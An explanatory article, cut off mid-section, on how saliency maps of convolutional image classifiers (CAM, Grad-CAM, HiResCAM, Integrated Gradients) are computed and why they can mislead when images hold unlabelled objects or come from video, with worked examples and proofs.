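# Why saliency maps of convolutional networks can mislead when objects are unlabelled or images come from video

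## How saliency maps are made and what people read into them

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image to show which parts of it counted towards an image classifier's answer. If the classifier outputs "greyhound", the map might colour one region red and the rest blue. Researchers devised most of the well-known methods between 2013 and 2017 for convolutional networks (CNNs), the kind of neural network that became standard in image recognition after 2012. The maps are still widely used. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of the field, lists object recognition and the reading of X-ray and MRI scans among their applications. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria describe the usual medical practice of showing a heatmap beside each prediction, on the assumption that a reader will notice when the model has relied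 on the wrong part of the image.

People often take a saliency map to show what the network has learned about the object named in the label. This interpretation is least reliable when the image also contains unlabelled objects or is a frame from a video.

### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers. A CNN slides filters, which are small blocks of numbers, over that grid. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath, adds the products and sets the sum to zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU). The results for one filter form a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps. Pooling steps between some layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only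 the largest value in each small block, so the later maps are much coarser than the image.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced the responses of an eight-layer network back to the pixels that caused them. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to unlabelled grass in the background of a set of photographs, not to the objects in front.

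The last step turns feature maps into class scores. Chapagai and colleagues used a standard CNN, DenseNet-121, which reduces a chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to 1,024 feature maps of only 10 by 10 cells. The network averages each map over its 100 cells, multiplies each average by a weight specific to the class, and adds up the results. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that links map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is then

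$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b_c ,$$

where $b_c$ is a constant known as the bias. The class score, or logit, can be any number. Where exactly one class should win, the network converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}$. The X-ray network has 14 possible findings, several of which may be present in the same patient, so it converts each score separately.

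The filters and weights start out as random numbers or as values carried over from another task, and training adjusts them. The usual training material is a large stock of pictures, each with an image-level label: one class name for the whole picture, with no mark of where the object is. Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million such pictures in 1,000 classes, from a collection called ImageNet. For each picture the training program measures how little probability the network gave to the correct label, works out how every filter and weight contributed to the shortfall, and nudges them all to reduce it. The procedure rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, wherever in the picture it lies. (X-ray labels can name several findings at once, but they too say nothing about place.)

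### Gradients, grey squares and weighted sums

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a case in which the answer is obvious. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A CNN's score is nothing so simple. Close to one particular image $I_0$, however, a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

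$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute derivative of the class score among the pixel's three colour values. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Where this input-gradient map is bright, a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The map describes only tiny changes around this one image, and because it uses absolute values, it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues also generated artificial images to suit a class. For that they preferred the class score to the probability, because the probability of "train" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall.

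Occlusion needs no calculus. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at every position. With the class score as the output, the value of the map at position $p$ is the fall in score when the square sits there:

$$O_c(p) = S_c(I) - S_c(I \text{ with a patch at } p \text{ covered}).$$

This is an intervention, in which the researcher changes one thing in the picture and measures how the score changes. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that it takes hundreds of runs of the network for a single image, and that the choice of a grey square rather than, say, a blurred circle is arbitrary. Zeiler and Fergus tested a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the network's top answer stayed "Pomeranian", but when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible, it became "tennis ball". The label named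 only one of the two objects, although the network had a class for both.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the feature maps instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that in a network that ends with averaging and a single layer of weights, one can swap the order of the sums in the formula for the class score. Add up the feature maps first, each multiplied by its weight for the class, and the result is a grid:

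$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The heatmap is that grid enlarged to the size of the image. The class score is the average of the grid's cells plus the bias, so each cell contributes a definite share of the score. To get networks with this structure, Zhou and colleagues had to retrain existing networks without their final layers, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

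Grad-CAM removes the need for surgery. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the built-in weights with an average of gradients, which any CNN can supply:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The number $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the class score changes, on average, when a single cell of feature map $k$ rises slightly. The ReLU discards negative cells, on the argument that they probably belong to other classes. In a network of the kind CAM requires, the two methods give the same picture except for a constant factor and the missing negative values. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays, and the largest discrepancy was about 0.000015 against a peak value of 31.25. For other networks, Bau finds no simple theoretical justification for averaging the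 gradients, but reports that it works well in practice.

Dozens of variants followed. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that most differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they take the maps from, and how they evaluate the result. Grad-CAM++, for example, addresses a weakness of Grad-CAM that Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues illustrated in *Grad-CAM++* (2017) with an invented grid of 80 cells. Three patterns in the object cover 15, 4 and 2 cells, and Grad-CAM gives their feature maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smaller patterns therefore fade from the heatmap, although they are just as important to the object.

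Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, passes the class score back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Its main rule is that the shares in each layer must add up to the score. *What is relevant in a text document?* sets out this rule for a network that classifies texts.

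### A heatmap worked by hand

Suppose a photograph shows a train. The front of the engine fills the top left quarter and the carriages the top right. Gravel lies at the bottom left and rails at the bottom right. Suppose also that the network is tiny, and that its last layer has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

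It is convenient to call $A^1$ the bodywork map and $A^2$ the rails map, although the filters of a real network come without names. Let the weights for the class "train" be 2 for bodywork and 1 for rails, with no bias. The bodywork map averages 6/4 = 1.5 and the rails map 4/4 = 1, so the class score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The CAM grid is

$$M_{\text{train}} = 2A^1 + 1A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

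The map's four cells add up to 16, so their average is 4, which equals the score. The rails and the carriages each account for 4 of the 16, a quarter of the total.

Suppose a second class, "bridge", has weight −1 for bodywork and 2 for rails. Its score is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and its grid has −4 and −2 in the top row and 0 and 8 in the bottom row. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the 8 on the rails. The same photograph and feature maps thus produce different heatmaps for "train" and "bridge" because the weights differ. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives "train" a probability of 97%.

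Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score changes when one of the map's cells changes. Raising any one cell of the bodywork map by 1 raises the "train" score by 2/4 = 0.5, and raising a cell of the rails map by 1 raises it by 0.25. With these weights, the grid is 2, 1, 0, 1, a quarter of the CAM value in every cell. The two maps look the same once a program stretches the values over its colour scale.

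The last step is enlargement. Software usually blends neighbouring cells according to distance, a method called bilinear interpolation. For an image of 4 by 4 pixels the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 7 & 5 & 4 \\ 6 & 5.5 & 4.5 & 4 \\ 2 & 2.5 & 3.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gravel quarter, at the bottom left, added nothing to the score, but its four pixels in the enlarged map hold 2, 2.5, 0 and 1. The nonzero values come entirely from the blending. In the X-ray network, each of the 100 cells is stretched over 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth edges of a published heatmap carry much less detail than they appear to.

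### Three questions and one picture

Saliency methods are meant to show which parts of the image affected the score, but they measure this effect differently. The input gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, occlusion measures the effect of covering a patch, and CAM measures each cell's share of a sum. A map is faithful if it marks what the network used, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. In the worked example, the CAM grid is faithful, and the rails belong in it because setting the rails response to zero lowers the score from 4 to 3. Methods do not always produce faithful maps, and a mathematical proof shows that Grad-CAM in particular can mark regions that the network did not use.

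People also use saliency maps to find the object in an image, and here the standard is a person's judgement. Someone draws a box or an outline around the object, and localisation is how well the hot area matches it. Early papers encouraged this use. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect high-gradient pixels to lie on the object, and entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where they reached 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%. Zhou and colleagues got down to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained with boxes. Those were striking results for methods trained without boxes, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues warned that agreement with people need not reflect what drove the network's decision. In the worked example, a box around the train leaves out the rails, so a map that hid the rails would localise better than one that faithfully showed what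 the network used. The choice of method alone can also change the apparent location. *endoExplain* (2026) studied bowel images that a CNN had scored with high confidence as showing a polyp. The hottest point missed the polyp in 50.6% of cases with Grad-CAM and in 4.1% with a variant called Eigen-CAM.

A saliency map concerns one score for one picture, so it doesn't show what the network has learned about the object across pictures in general, including ones it has yet to process. In the worked example, the 8 in the top left corner could come from headlamps, yellow paint or the straight edge of a roof. The grid also doesn't show whether the network would recognise the same engine on a museum floor. *xAI-CV* similarly notes that the maps mark important pixels without indicating which concept, "bird beak" or just "bright area", made them important.

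Some papers treat a map that explains a network's score as evidence of what the network has learned. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) presents a map of a handwritten 4, bright on the upright stroke and the cross-bar, as confirmation that the model has learned a meaningful feature detector. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven methods to CNNs for chest X-rays and concluded that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy and not on quirks of the dataset, though it acknowledges that it never measured the maps against marked regions. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) is more careful. It interprets its Grad-CAM images as a sign that the network learned features of an enlarged heart, but adds that such images can suggest hypotheses and do not establish causes. Part of the trouble is the lack of consensus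 on what the maps are for, which *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports. It also notes that even a question about a single score is ambiguous, because "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different heatmaps.

The vocabulary can add to the confusion. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their heatmap as showing "where the model has to look", and writers on CNNs often call such heatmaps attention maps, as *Attention IoU* (2025) does for Grad-CAM. In what follows, "attention map" means a saliency map of a CNN. Transformers, a newer family of networks that cut an image into patches, have attention weights, which are a different quantity. These weights set how much each patch draws on every other patch while the network computes its answer, and by themselves they are not tied to any class score. A heatmap of these weights is one of several things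 that can be called a transformer's saliency map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that even "Grad-CAM" has no single meaning for transformers, because researchers apply it to different internal quantities.

### A train on rails, a frame of tennis

Photographs of trains nearly always include rails. When such a photograph is labelled only "train", the rails are an unlabelled object, visible in the image but absent from its label. *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) uses this example, along with snowmobiles and snow, to show that image-level labels alone are not enough to tell an object from something that always appears with it. When a saliency map highlights the rails, the map may therefore be faulty, or it may accurately show that the network learned from its training images to count rails as evidence for trains.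 Readers who expect the map to show where the train is will suspect the map, while those who expect it to show what the network has learned may conclude that the network cannot tell trains from rails. That conclusion is too strong, since three quarters of the score in the worked example came from the train.

Saliency maps sometimes highlight only an object that the network has no label for. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows a photograph of a dog beside a copy of the book itself. The CNN VGG-16 classified the image as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%, but Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book, for which the network had no class. The heatmap alone isn't enough to tell whether the network used the book in some way or Grad-CAM misfired, and the chapter concludes "We just do not know" about its examples in general.

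Labels often fit individual images less well when the images come from video. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) describes a collection of clips for training action classifiers, with classes such as "playing tennis". Each label applies to a whole clip, so when the clip is cut into stills, every frame gets the same label. One frame might show a player standing at the baseline between points, with the ball out of shot. A person could not draw a box around "playing tennis" in that frame. Zhou and colleagues found that their map for "brushing teeth" highlighted the toothbrush, so one might expect this map to highlight the racket. But heat on the racket, the court lines or the player's raised arm would each look reasonable, and nobody has marked which is right. A frame of the crowd from the same clip would get a heatmap too. The usual method rescales each map to its own highest value,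 so unless the map is zero everywhere, it will contain a bright red spot, however low the score for "playing tennis" is.

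## What the mathematics of the maps allows them to say

Before any rescaling, a CAM has an exact relation to the class score. In a network that ends in global average pooling (the averaging of each feature map over all its cells) and a single layer of weights, the cells of the CAM add up to

$$\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = Z\,(S_c - b_c).$$

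Apart from the bias, the values of the CAM add up to the class score times the number of cells. This follows from writing out the definition of the CAM, swapping the order of the sums and substituting the formula for the class score. It holds for any image and any training, including when the network's answer is wrong or the class is nowhere in the image.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map is a "spatial rearrangement" of evidence already in the score. Suppose a network gives a high "train" score to a photograph of empty track. The CAM has to add up to that score, so it will contain plenty of heat even though no train is there. A hot map therefore gives no reason to believe the answer beyond the high score itself. The map does add location, since the train's score of 4 could come from 16 units on the engine or 16 units on the rails. Whether location helps to catch wrong answers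 is an empirical question, which Chapagai and colleagues tested on hospital X-rays.

### Clipping and constants

The equation applies to the raw grid, but readers see the grid after clipping and rescaling. For the class "bridge", the raw cells of −4, −2, 0 and 8 add up to 2, which matches the score of 0.5. Clipping sets the negative cells to zero, so the sum becomes 8 and the heatmap doesn't show that the engine lowered the score for "bridge".

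Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out a stranger problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. It does change the CAM. Suppose a second network works exactly like the first, except that every cell of every class's grid is 4 lower. The "train" grid becomes

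$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -4 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the "train" score falls from 4 to 0, and the "bridge" score falls from 0.5 to −3.5. The gap is still 3.5 and the probability of "train" is still 97%. The two networks agree on every picture, yet the second one's heatmap has lost the carriages and the rails and shows only the front of the engine. Kim and colleagues note that rescaling between the lowest and the highest cell, instead of clipping at zero, cures this particular fault.

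Subtracting one class's grid from the other's avoids the ambiguity as well, because the constant cancels:

$$M_{\text{train}} - M_{\text{bridge}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 6 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These cells add up to 14, four times the gap of 3.5. The rails are now negative because they add 1 to the "train" score but 2 to the "bridge" score, so erasing them would raise the probability of "train" from 97% to 99%. The rails therefore raise the score for "train" but lower its probability, and a standard heatmap shows only their effect on the score. In the X-ray network, which converts each score to a probability separately, a constant shift would change the probabilities, so two networks that differ only by such a shift would no longer be equivalent.

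Kim and colleagues' remedy, CALM, makes location part of the network's calculation. For each cell, the network estimates the probability that the decisive cue lies there and that the class is correct, and these probabilities add up to the class probability. CALM requires redesigning the last layers and retraining the network, and it reduces classification accuracy somewhat.

### One weight for a whole feature map

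Some CNNs, such as VGG16, pass their last feature maps to dense layers instead of global average pooling. Every cell of every feature map then has its own weight, so a response at the top of the image can affect the output when the same response at the bottom does not. Grad-CAM cannot show this difference because it gives each feature map one weight for all positions.

The train photograph is enough to show the damage. Keep the two feature maps, and let the network end in one dense layer with these weights for "train":

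$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower weights are all zero, so the network cannot use anything in the bottom row. Its score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, all of it from the bodywork. The rails sit at the bottom right, and erasing them would leave the score at 3. Grad-CAM averages the four weights of each map, which gives 0.25 for bodywork and 0.125 for rails, and the heatmap is

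$$0.25\,A^1 + 0.125\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The heatmap is as hot on the rails as on the carriages. After rescaling, it is exactly the heatmap of the earlier network with average pooling, which took a quarter of its score from the rails, so a reader could not tell the two networks apart from their heatmaps.

Averaging the weights can also hide a feature the network uses. If the rails weights are changed to −0.5 at the top left, 0.5 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere, the rails supply 2 of a total score of 5, but their average weight is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves them blank. The map then has heat only on the bodywork, which could falsely reassure someone checking for a shortcut.

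### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that the fault is not peculiar to hand-picked numbers. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a max-pooling step and one linear layer that produces the class score. They set to zero every weight connected to the lower half of the pooled feature maps. All the filter values and remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, as in a network before training. If $V$ is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$, taken over the random draws, satisfies

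$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is their size afterwards, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values under the filter at that position. The right-hand side is positive wherever the image patch is not completely black. It does not depend on whether the position lies in the half that the network can use, so two equally bright patches get the same bound.

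Each filter's Grad-CAM weight is an average of random numbers, as likely to be negative as positive. The weighted sum at any position is therefore positive in about half of the draws, and the ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so the average is positive. Zeroing the lower weights shrinks the Grad-CAM weights equally for all positions.

Since Grad-CAM values cannot be negative, a positive average shows only that the unusable half lights up for some random draws of the weights. The theorem also gives a lower bound on that average, but for 20 filters or fewer the bound is zero or negative, so it cannot show whether Grad-CAM highlights the unusable half. A larger limitation is that the theorem covers random weights rather than trained ones. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 summary for the conference IJCAI, calls this the main limitation of the analysis.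 It defends the assumption of a single linear layer because that design has been dominant since ResNet, a family of CNNs from 2015. But ResNets put global average pooling before that layer, and with pooling Grad-CAM matches the CAM, so the theorem does not apply to them.

To test whether the fault survives training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps are 14 by 14 cells. In the first dense layer, the researchers fixed at zero all weights from the lower nine rows, so that only the top five rows could affect the answer. Because each cell responds to a wide patch of the image, this hid only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%). The network still ranked the correct class first for 66.5% of test images, against 71.5% for the same network without the zeros. The loss was probably small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their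 subject in the middle.

They then made 200 test images with an animal in the usable part and another animal of the same kind at the bottom. Half were pasted together from two ImageNet photographs. The other half came from the image generator DALL·E 3, with prompts for one animal stacked on top of another. For each heatmap $\Lambda$, enlarged to the size of the image, they measured

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{bottom 54 rows}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2},$$

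and reported it multiplied by 100. To compute it, square every pixel's heat, add up the squares in the bottom band, take the square root, and divide by the same quantity for the whole map. A score of 0 means that the band is blank, and 100 that all the heat is in it.

Grad-CAM scored an average of 22.7 on the pasted images, with a standard deviation of 13.4, and 21.6 on the generated images. The score isn't the percentage of heat in the band. A map with the same heat everywhere would score about 49, the square root of 24%, so Grad-CAM put less heat on the lower animal than an even spread would have, but it should have put none there. Seven of the eight methods compared had this fault. Grad-CAM++ scored 28.8 on the pasted images, and Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score and takes the dominant pattern in the feature maps, scored 51.7. Eigen-CAM was also the variant whose hottest point rarely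 missed the polyp in the bowel images described earlier. Responding to whatever stands out can make a method good at finding objects but bad at showing what the network used.

HiResCAM, the eighth method, scored 0.0 on both sets.

### Multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already traced the trouble to the averaging of gradients, and their method leaves that step out. HiResCAM multiplies each cell of each feature map by its own gradient and adds up the products over the feature maps:

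$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

If a network ends in one dense layer, the gradients are the weights of that layer. HiResCAM's products of gradients and activations are then the terms that the network adds to get the class score, so the map sums to the score minus the bias. In the train example with the lower weights at zero, HiResCAM gives 2 and 1 in the top row and zeros below, a total of 3. With a global-average-pooling head, every gradient in feature map $k$ equals $w_k^c/Z$, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both reduce to CAM. The choice between the three methods therefore makes no difference for ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, provided the user takes the last feature maps.

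Draelos and Carin also measured the gap on networks that had not been deliberately blinded. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, replaced the pooling head with one dense layer, and trained both on image-level labels from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 classes. The distance between the Grad-CAM map and the terms that make up the score was above zero for every class, from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero throughout because it draws the terms of the score, so the real evidence for HiResCAM is the proof rather than this measurement.

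Grad-CAM nevertheless did better on localisation. Draelos and Carin measured the overlap between each heatmap and the object's outline as a share of the total area the two cover. The average was 31.8% with Grad-CAM and 29.1% with HiResCAM for the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% for the DenseNet. Crowd workers who compared the two maps side by side mostly found Grad-CAM's heat larger and more focused on the object. Like Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Draelos and Carin reject such overlap as a test of whether a map is faithful. They add that overlap can test the network once the method is known to be faithful, and they take their low figures as a sign that both networks made some use of backgrounds and accompanying objects. They may be right, but a heatmap would also overlap little with the outline of a whole dog if the network used only the dog's face.

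HiResCAM's guarantee ends with the single dense layer. With two or more, Draelos and Carin claim no proof, and a small example shows what can go wrong. Let $a$ be the network's response to the engine and $b$ its response to the rails, both equal to 4, and let the later layers compute

$$S = 4 - \text{ReLU}(4 - a - b).$$

The score rises with either response until it reaches 4 and then stays there. At $a + b = 8$ the score has long since levelled off, so a tiny change in either response doesn't affect it and both gradients are zero. The HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps are therefore blank, although the score would be 0 if the engine and the rails were both missing. HiResCAM scored 0.0 in the masked VGG16, which has three dense layers, because zero weights produce zero gradients however many layers follow. This result doesn't show that the rest of the HiResCAM map was right.

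### From a cell to the pixels

Even a map that is exactly right about cells must be enlarged to fit over the image, and no theorem covers that step. A cell's receptive field is the region of the image whose pixels can affect it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in a deep network such as ResNet-50, this region is usually far larger than the patch that the software colours for that cell.

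The masked VGG16 illustrates the size of the error. Each cell of its last feature maps covers 16 by 16 pixels in the enlarged map, so the five usable rows of cells occupy roughly the top 80 rows of pixels. Their receptive fields reach down to row 170. HiResCAM's enlarged map is blank from row 89 down, or 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% is out of the network's reach. The 82 rows in between can change the score, but a reader of the map would think that they cannot. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report this as HiResCAM's remaining fault.

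This makes the maps hard to interpret when objects are unlabelled. Heat over the rails may come from a cell that responded to the wheels just above them, and heat over the engine may come partly from the track. A CAM with 10 by 10 cells can't show which object the network responded to, even if it represents each cell accurately.

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) tries a better way of enlarging the map. It builds on the finding that the pixels at the centre of a receptive field have the most influence, which falls off towards the edges in a bell shape. It therefore replaces the usual blending of neighbouring cells with bell-shaped spots of a matching width. The enlarged map shows where influence could have come from in general, but not which of those pixels mattered in a particular picture, because each cell holds only one number. The shape of the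 receptive field can also create patterns in the map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes this in DeepLab, a network whose filters skip pixels at regular intervals, where the CAM comes out as a chequerboard even when the object is in one place.

Coarseness also limits how one can test the maps. *NObSP* (2026), which introduces a new variant of CAM, first used a test that changes individual pixels and checks whether the score moves as the map suggests. Every CAM method scored close to zero. The paper attributes this to the mismatch of scale, and switched to changing whole patches about the size of a cell. On that test, over 4,784 evaluations, Grad-CAM had the highest average at 0.606, against 0.597 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.572 for Eigen-CAM. A heatmap may therefore be somewhat reliable for patches even though it is unreliable for single pixels.

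### Methods that add up exactly

Other methods assign importance directly to pixels and avoid enlargement. The best known are Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt .$$

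SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average effect on the output. Both methods are complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that completeness is a theorem about the method, so it doesn't depend on the dataset or network. It therefore holds both for a network that relies on the rails and for one that doesn't.

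Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, studied whether the value a method assigns to a feature can be used to infer how the model behaves, for instance whether the output would change if the feature changed. They proved that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, any method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing. This happens because completeness ties the values to the baseline, which may be far from the picture. A rich class contains models that behave alike near the picture but differ on the way to the baseline, and also models that have the same values but behave differently near the picture.

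The network with the ceiling computes $S = 4 - \text{ReLU}(4 - a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs for the engine and the rails. A second network computes $S = (a + b)/2$. Both score 4 when $a = b = 4$ and 0 when $a = b = 0$. With $a = b = 0$ as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP each assign 2 to the engine and 2 to the rails in both networks. Removing the rails leaves the first network's score at 4 but lowers the second's to 2. A value of 2 on the rails therefore doesn't show whether the network would lose half its score without them or none of it.

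The theorems show that such methods can fail, not that they fail on every network or every picture. The plain gradient still describes the effect of very small changes, and it is zero for the first network and 0.5 for the second. The theorems also need a rich class of models. In a network with a pooling head, the step from the last feature maps to the class score is only a weighted sum, so a CAM does show how far the score would fall if a cell's responses were zero. The theorems do not apply to Grad-CAM in a network with dense layers, because it is not complete there, but this does not make it more reliable, as the masked VGG16 shows. Nor do the theorems rule out interventions. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that, once the question is stated exactly, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can beat more elaborate methods. The choice of alterations still matters. In the network with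 the ceiling, the score falls only when both the engine and the rails are covered.

Later replies have mostly concerned the axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) added a third requirement, sensitivity, which requires a value of zero for any feature that never affects the output. They showed that, for smooth models, every complete, linear and sensitive method equals the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also varies smoothly with the model, the remainder is at most $L\,d\,M/2$, where $L$ limits how fast the attributions can change as the model changes, $d$ is the number of input values and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature. A plain weighted sum has no curvature, so all such methods agree on it, as they do on $(a+b)/2$. The bound is loose for images because a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528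 input values, and a ReLU network has sharp bends where curvature is unbounded. In the network with the ceiling, gradient times input gives zero for both features and Integrated Gradients gives 2 for each, so the Integrated Gradients values come entirely from the remainder.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They start with models that output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, which are so simple that the right attribution values seem obvious, and add them together to build larger models. Different choices of attribution values for the simple models give different existing methods. People who disagree about which method is right can therefore argue about those choices instead, which may be easier.

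A further limit comes from training rather than from the map. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature in order, not that the scores add up to the model's output. (The paper's introduction wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness in the adding-up sense is incompatible with linearity; Integrated Gradients has both.) The proof assumes that equally good models can rank the correlated features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, but they worked mainly with tabular data and decision trees, so the size of the effect in CNNs is a guess. Rails and trains are very strongly correlated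 in photographs, however. Two networks trained on the same pictures from different random starts could divide the "train" score differently between them, and a faithful map of one network would then be a poor guide to the other.

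## What a classifier learns about objects nobody labelled

How a network divides a score between the train and the rails is settled in training, and an image-level label gives training little to go on. Take a CNN that ends in global average pooling and a picture whose label is class $y$. Training lowers the loss $-\log P_y$, and one step of size $\eta$ changes the weight between feature map $k$ and class $c$ by

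$$\Delta w_k^c = \eta\,(t_c - P_c)\,\bar A^k ,$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class, and $\bar A^k$ is the average of the feature map over its cells. The average carries no information about position. A feature map that responds to rails gains weight for "train" just as one that responds to the engine does, and the size of the gain depends only on how strongly it responds.

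In the worked example, the bodywork map averages 1.5 and the rails map 1. Suppose every training picture of a train has those averages, and no other picture contains bodywork or rails. With weights $a$ for bodywork and $b$ for rails, the "train" score is $1.5a + b$ in every train picture, so training can only determine that sum. The weight pairs (2, 1), (8/3, 0) and (0, 4) all give a score of 4 and the same loss. The CAM puts a quarter of its heat on the rails with the first pair, none with the second and all of it with the third, and each map is faithful to the network it comes from.

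If both weights start at zero and only the last layer learns, the weights grow in proportion to the averages, and the rails contribute 31% of the score. Real training adjusts the filters too, so the split also depends on the random initial weights and which pattern the filters learn first.

### Rails in nine train pictures out of ten

Co-occurrence, meaning that two things appear together more often than by chance, is rarely perfect in real images. Suppose half of all pictures show trains, and rails appear in 90% of the train pictures and 5% of the others. The network also has a train detector that fires on 95% of the train pictures and 2% of the others. Within each group, the two cues occur independently.

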